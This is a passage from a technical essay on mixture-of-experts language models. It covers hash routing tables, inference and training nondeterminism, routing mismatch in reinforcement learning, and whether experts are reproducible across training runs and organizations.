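- If it groups words by meaning, similar words should have more experts in common than unrelated words do. Two random sets of six experts out of 256 share 6 × 6 / 256 = 0.14 experts on average. If pairs like "Monday" and "Tuesday" typically shared three, chance could not explain it.

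The answer would affect what "fixed" means for this model. A random table contains no information about language. A table balanced by word counts reflects the text behind those counts, so it might reveal something about the mix of languages in DeepSeek's training data. A table taken from an earlier model's router, as in StableMoE, would be a product of training that DeepSeek froze before the final run. The tests can't show whether DeepSeek used the first random table it drew or the best of a thousand.

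Outside developers who train a new model with this design have to fill in the routing table themselves. The GitCode change, which the project has adopted, fills it by adding an offset to the token ID and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of experts. With offsets from 0 to 5 and 256 experts, token 10 gets experts 10 to 15 and token 11 gets experts 11 to 16. Tokens with neighbouring IDs therefore share five of their six experts, and the vocabulary has only 256 different sets of experts, with about 500 tokens per set. Loading DeepSeek's released files replaces this placeholder with the original table.

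## Whether runs and organizations can reproduce the same experts

Suppose a researcher has worked out what expert 12 does in one model. Whether the description still holds elsewhere depends on what "elsewhere" means:

- the same finished model, processing the same text again
- a repeat of the same training run, with the same settings and starting weights
- a new training run with a different random seed, and so different starting weights
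- a model that another organization trains on its own data, with its own vocabulary

A fixed table that maps token IDs to experts makes it much easier to select the same experts again in a finished model. It helps less with reproducing those experts in another training run, and less still at another organization.

### Running the same model twice

The rounding differences that complicate audits can also make two runs of the same model select different experts. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might compute expert 7's score as the sum of 4.00 and four terms of 0.004. Adding the small terms to 4.00 one at a time gives 4.00, because 4.004 rounds down every time. Adding the small terms together first gives 0.016, and the total rounds to 4.02. If expert 8 scores 4.01 either way, the first order of addition selects expert 8 and the second selects expert 7. Real computers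 keep more digits, so only much closer scores can change order. But when they do, a different expert runs, and the output can change by far more than the rounding error.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of addition between runs to changes in the batch of requests. Software divides up long sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling, so one user's result depends on how busy the server is. When a finished model processes exactly the same batch, it normally gives exactly the same result. The post rejects the common explanation that parts of the GPU finish in an unpredictable order.

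The company gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

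*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports repeated tests in which only the surrounding batch changed. The dense Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time, but the dense Qwen3-14B gave two different answers, as did the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gpt-oss-20b model gave three or four. Because a dense model's answers also varied, and the tests recorded text but not routes, a changed answer is not evidence of a changed route.

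Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of differences in routes, in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, then ran the same text and weights through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one of the model's 48 layers. If the differences were independent, over 99% of tokens would have had one, so they must cluster somewhat on certain tokens. Routes probably differ more between two programs than between runs of one program under heavy and light load, so 10% is likely to be high for ordinary use.

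### What a token table does and doesn't fix

A hash table selects experts by looking up a whole number, without comparing scores, so near-ties can't occur. The selected experts still produce rounded outputs, which later layers use.

Zhu traced how DeepSeek-V4-Flash's response to the prompt "why the sheep" changed when the experts' outputs were added in a different order and precision. In the last of the three hash layers, the table selected the same six experts, but the layer's output changed by up to 0.038. In the next layer, which has the model's first learned router, expert 225 had originally taken the last of the six places by a margin of 0.003. The router's scores changed by up to 0.014, and expert 143 replaced it. The first four generated tokens stayed the same, but the model then described the sheep as not in the "pen", where it had originally used "fold".

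Hash tables in every layer would have kept the routes the same, but the text could still have differed. The model also chooses each token by comparing scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, as two experts can be, a small difference in the scores can change which one it chooses.

Other users' text in the same batch can also change a token's route, even without any rounding, if each expert has a capacity limit. Suppose an expert can take two tokens per batch and "bank" is assigned to expert 2. If two tokens from another user's request come first, the expert is full, and in many systems "bank" then skips the layer. A token table doesn't solve this problem, because it determines which expert "bank" should go to but not whether that expert has room. Removing the limit does solve it, and many current models have none.

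In expert-choice routing, the tokens in a batch compete for each expert, so a token's route depends on the other tokens in its batch. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) removes this dependence by replacing the competition with a cutoff score. The paper reports performance comparable to that of expert choice over large batches.

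Learned routes can also be exactly repeatable. Integers give the same sum in any order, so *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) runs the entire model in integers. Its routes for OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B depend only on the weights and the input, whichever computer runs the model. However, the integer version of a model may select different experts from the original.

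The more usual remedy is to fix the order of the additions, which slows the model. In a test with the dense Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds for a set of requests that normally took 26. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models in SGLang's deterministic mode. A hash lookup makes the selection of experts repeatable with almost no slowdown, but making the answers repeatable still slows the rest of the model.

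### Repeating a training run exactly

During training, a flipped selection also changes which expert learns from the token. The weights then differ slightly, which flips more selections at the next step.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant GPU routines, which prevent the first flip. They give a token the same result, to the last bit, wherever it sits in a batch. To achieve this, DeepSeek mostly stopped splitting each long sum among several parts of the GPU, a common technique for small batches. For attention, it wrote two routines that add in the same order, one for a fully loaded GPU and one for the leftover work.

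The other property is determinism, meaning that the same computation gives the same bits every time. This is difficult mostly when computing gradients, because many processors add to the same number in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each processor its own storage and then adds up the results in a fixed order. The experts add another problem, because several GPUs send data to the one that holds an expert, and the order of arrival can affect the sum. DeepSeek works out the order of the tokens in advance and keeps each sender's data separate.

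The company says these routines slow the model very little, but it doesn't report training V4 twice to check whether the runs match. Learned routing doesn't itself prevent exact repetition, because two nearly tied scores will rank the same way every time if the additions that produce them are always done in the same order.

If anything changes between runs, they diverge quickly. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained 80 small models to measure this. Most had 16 experts per layer, four of them active, and trained on 20 million tokens. Xin kept the seed, data and settings the same and changed only the layout, which is how the processes divide up the batch and the experts. Xin first confirmed on a tiny model that repeating three training steps with the same layout gave identical weights.

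The table compares finished models by KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The table's values are scaled so that 1 is the divergence between two models with different seeds.

| What changed | Difference in predictions | Selections that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, from the start | 0.80 | 92% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.81 | 93% |
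| Order of the training text | 1.46 | 96% |
| Layout, after 10% of training | about 0.35 | 58% to 61% |
| Layout, after 84% of training | about 0.02 | 15% |
| Layout, in a dense model | 0.12 | none to compare |

None of these changes made the models noticeably better or worse. The final loss ranged from 4.576 to 4.610 across layouts and from 4.582 to 4.626 across seeds.

Xin counts a selection as different if even one of the four experts changed, so the 92% figure overstates how much the routes differed. All four experts matched in 8% of selections, compared with about 0.05% if the selections were unrelated and spread evenly over the 1,820 ways to choose four experts out of 16.

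The flips began at near-ties. At step 16, the typical flipped selection had a margin 380 to 700 times smaller than the typical unchanged one. Later, after the weights had moved, selections with wide margins flipped too. Near-ties became more common with more, smaller experts, rising from 2.7% of selections with eight experts to 23.3% with 64. The share of selections that differed at the end also rose, from 68% to nearly all. Part of this increase occurred because the number of active experts grew from two to 16, and larger sets have more ways to differ. The predictions did not diverge more with more experts, which suggests that many of the small experts were interchangeable.

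This study did not include a hash-routed model, which would have been the obvious control. A hash table would rule out flips, so such a model might stay as close to its twin as the dense model did. But the dense model's difference was 0.12 with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.58 with 16-bit arithmetic, which is closer to normal practice. A hash table would probably make training less sensitive to rounding, but reproducing the same weights would still require deterministic software and the same layout. Xin notes that NVIDIA's software for exact repetition also requires a fixed layout.

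### When writing and training use different routes

Route flips cause problems in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most systems generate the attempts with one program and compute the gradients with another. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes one such system, gives the example of a token that uses experts 2 and 7 during generation but experts 2 and 8 during training. Expert 8 then learns from a result that expert 7 helped produce.

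Ma and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.0015 between the two programs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model. Some of their training runs collapsed. Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, has three steps:

1. While the model writes, the software records the selected experts for every token in every layer.
2. During training, each layer runs the recorded experts, whatever its own router would select.
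3. The layer still computes the gate weights from its current scores, so the router keeps learning.

In the example, suppose the training program's scores are 1.50 for expert 2, 0.99 for expert 7 and 1.00 for expert 8. The router would select experts 2 and 8, but replay uses experts 2 and 7, with gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Like DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing, replay combines a stored selection with current parameters.

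Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's, and Ma and colleagues report that it prevented collapse. However, in tests on two systems, *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% but rewards rose along the same path with and without it. Replay made each training step 1.9% slower in one system and 32% slower in the other. Recording the routes for a 20,000-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B takes nearly eight million expert numbers, or about 31 megabytes. A hash layer would need no record, because the text already determines its routes.

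Besides rounding, the mismatch can also arise because the model that wrote an attempt is several updates older than the one being trained. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of replay by which of these causes they address. Reusing the routes from the program that wrote the attempt addresses both, while reusing routes that the training program computed before the update addresses only the age of the weights. Deterministic software can't remove a routing difference caused by older weights, but a hash table does so in the layers it routes, because the old and new weights use the same table.

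Jin and colleagues object to replay because it withholds training from the experts that the current router would select. In the example, expert 8 learns nothing from the token, even though the router now prefers it. Their alternative, Router Drift Control, leaves the routes alone and discards the attempts whose routes have changed most. For each attempt, it calculates

D = (1/L) Σₗ ½ Σₑ |uₗₑ − vₗₑ|

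Here L is the number of layers, uₗₑ is expert e's share of the selections in layer l during writing, and vₗₑ is its share during training. If a layer's four experts had shares of 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% during writing and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% during training, that layer would contribute 0.1. The method discards the 8% of attempts with the highest scores, comparing only attempts of similar length. The score D can miss changes that cancel out, since it stays at zero if one token moves from expert 7 to expert 8 and another moves from expert 8 to expert 7.

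Reproducing the same experts requires knowing the routes, because a model's output probabilities don't identify them. Suppose experts 7 and 8 give the same output for a certain hidden state, and the router would give either one the same gate weight. Running experts 2 and 7 then gives exactly the same result as running 2 and 8, so every later probability is also the same. Yet training would change expert 7 in one case and expert 8 in the other. Exact equality must be rare in real models, so this example doesn't show that outputs usually fail to identify the route. But two models can give the same answers throughout a test while using different experts.

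In a test where text generation and training ran asynchronously, the best accuracy on two years of AIME, a maths competition, averaged 65.4% with Router Drift Control and 60.9% with replay. This comparison favours Router Drift Control, which combines a filter with reweighting tokens by how much their probabilities had changed. Reweighting alone scored 59.9%, so the filter seems to have added 5.5 points. When each batch of attempts was used for only one update, the filter made almost no difference on the same problems (75.5% with it and 75.7% without).

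### New seeds and new numbers

An expert's number is arbitrary in a model with learned routing. If you swap experts 12 and 40 and also swap their columns in the router, the layer adds up the same outputs with the same weights. A layer with 64 experts has 64! (about 10⁸⁹) equivalent orders, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a run ends up with. Knowing that expert 12 handles possessives in one run therefore doesn't help predict what expert 12 will do in the next.

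If runs share a hash table, expert 12 receives the same words in every run, and swapping its weights with expert 40's would give both experts the wrong words. A learned table such as StableMoE's would have the same effect if both runs used the same copy.

The weights can still differ completely, because each expert starts from new random values and its neurons can be reordered, just as experts can. The hidden states differ too. The fifth entry of the hidden state might help to mark plurals in one run and do something unrelated in another. The two versions of expert 12 therefore receive the same words represented differently. Sharing a frozen random router helps even less, because each of its columns is a direction in the hidden state, and two runs may use that direction for different things.

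With learned routing, researchers have to pair up the experts before they can compare them across runs. *PRISM* (2026) does this for an image model that learns from several existing models, its teachers, using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the best overall match. After pairing, experts favoured particular teachers in the same pattern with each seed, most clearly in the early and middle layers. This suggests that separate runs can produce similar experts, but the teachers provide a ready-made way to divide the work, which ordinary text lacks. Choosing the best pairing also makes any two sets of experts look somewhat alike.

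*Beyond Routing* compares experts with different codes by checking whether they represent the same pairs of images as similar, whatever their weights. The study trained ten image models from different seeds for each of three expert counts, then grouped experts across the runs. But even within one model, experts had very similar patterns of similarity between images, although different images activated them most strongly. A close match in another run might therefore not be the expert's true counterpart.

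### The figure of 500 times chance

Ternovtsii and Bilak made the most direct comparison of language-model experts across seeds, and they report functional overlap about 500 times above random. They compared two runs of a model with 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer and learned cosine routing:

1. For each expert, they listed the 20 words whose probability its output vector raises most.
2. They compared each list from one run with all 1,024 lists in the other run and kept the best match.
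3. They scored the match by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists together.

The best matches averaged 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in another, or about five shared words out of 20. The reported figure for chance is 0.0003.

However, that is the expected score for one random pair of lists, and the experiment kept the best match out of 1,024. With a vocabulary of 32,000, two random lists share a word about 1.2% of the time. Among 1,024 random lists, around a dozen would share one word with a given expert's list, and the best match would score about 0.03. The real overlap is therefore about five times what chance would produce, rather than 500 times. Even five may be too high, because the calculation treats all words as equally likely, and some words may appear in many experts' lists.

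An overlap of five words in 20 still suggests that some roles recur, but far less consistently than the paper's phrase "Different Weights, Same Functions" implies. The weights were no more alike than random vectors, with a best-match cosine of 0.107 against about 0.116 expected by chance. This gives little evidence either way, because even experts with identical roles would have dissimilar weights if the two runs encoded their hidden states differently.

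### A swap test for hash-routed experts

The comparison between seeds used learned routing, so it can't show whether a shared table makes experts more alike. The direct test would be to move an expert from one hash-routed run to the same position in another. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It could work as follows:

1. Train models A and B on the same text with the same tokenizer and hash tables but different seeds.
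2. Run both on a separate text and find the rotation M that best turns B's hidden states at the chosen layer into A's.
3. Replace B's expert 12 with A's expert 12, using M to translate: E(h) = E₁₂(hM)Mᵀ, where E₁₂ is A's expert and Mᵀ reverses the rotation.
4. Measure how much B's loss rises on text containing the words that the table assigns to expert 12.
5. Repeat the measurement with A's expert 40 in that position, and with no expert there at all.

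Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 when A's expert 12 is used as the replacement, by 0.30 when A's expert 40 is used, and by 0.25 when there is no expert. The table would then have led both versions of expert 12 to learn much the same function. If both replacements raised the loss as much as having no expert, either the experts would have learned different functions or M would be a poor translation. Swapping a whole layer of experts at once would help distinguish these explanations, because with a good translation the complete set should work even if single experts don't.

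Repeating the test on two models with learned routers, after pairing up their experts, would show what the hash table contributes. If those experts transferred equally well, the table would save researchers from having to pair experts but wouldn't make the experts more reproducible.

I expect A's expert 12 to do better than A's expert 40 because expert 12 has trained on the right words. I'm more interested in how close it would come to B's own expert.

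### Another organization's vocabulary

A hash table depends on a particular vocabulary. Two organizations could both use the earlier rule, which sends each token to the expert given by its ID modulo 4, and still route the same word differently. The first organization's vocabulary might split "riverbank" into "river", with ID 1, and "bank", with ID 2, which go to experts 1 and 2. The second's might treat "riverbank" as a single token with ID 7, which goes to expert 3. If "bank" has ID 5 in the second vocabulary, it goes to expert 1 instead of expert 2.

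Listing words instead of IDs in the table would give "bank" the same expert in both models, but it wouldn't help with "riverbank", which has no entry in the first organization's table. The number of experts also has to match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's table refers to 256 experts, so it wouldn't work in the V4 Nano design, which has only 80.

Even with the same vocabulary and routing table, two organizations would train different experts if their data differed. In a law firm's documents, "charge" mostly means an accusation or a fee, while in a physics laboratory's it mostly means an electrical property. The table would send the word to the same expert in both models, but that expert would learn different things about it. Labels such as "medical text" carry over between organizations more easily because they don't depend on how a tokenizer splits words, but an expert's function would still depend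 on which organization's medical text it was trained on.

What organizations would have to share depends on what they want to reproduce:

| Goal | What they need in common |
|---|---|
| The same expert numbers for the same text | Tokenizer, hash tables and number of experts |
| Experts with similar training examples | The same, plus similar training text |
| Experts that can move between models | Matching layer sizes, plus a common starting model or a reliable way to translate hidden states |
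| Identical experts from separate training | Starting weights, data in the same order, all settings, deterministic software and machine layout |

Organizations have had the most success with the third row, and they did not need hash tables. FlexOlmo's separately trained experts work together because their shared, frozen layers keep the hidden states compatible. If the experts must be identical, publishing the finished weights is easier than retraining, and it works with any kind of router.
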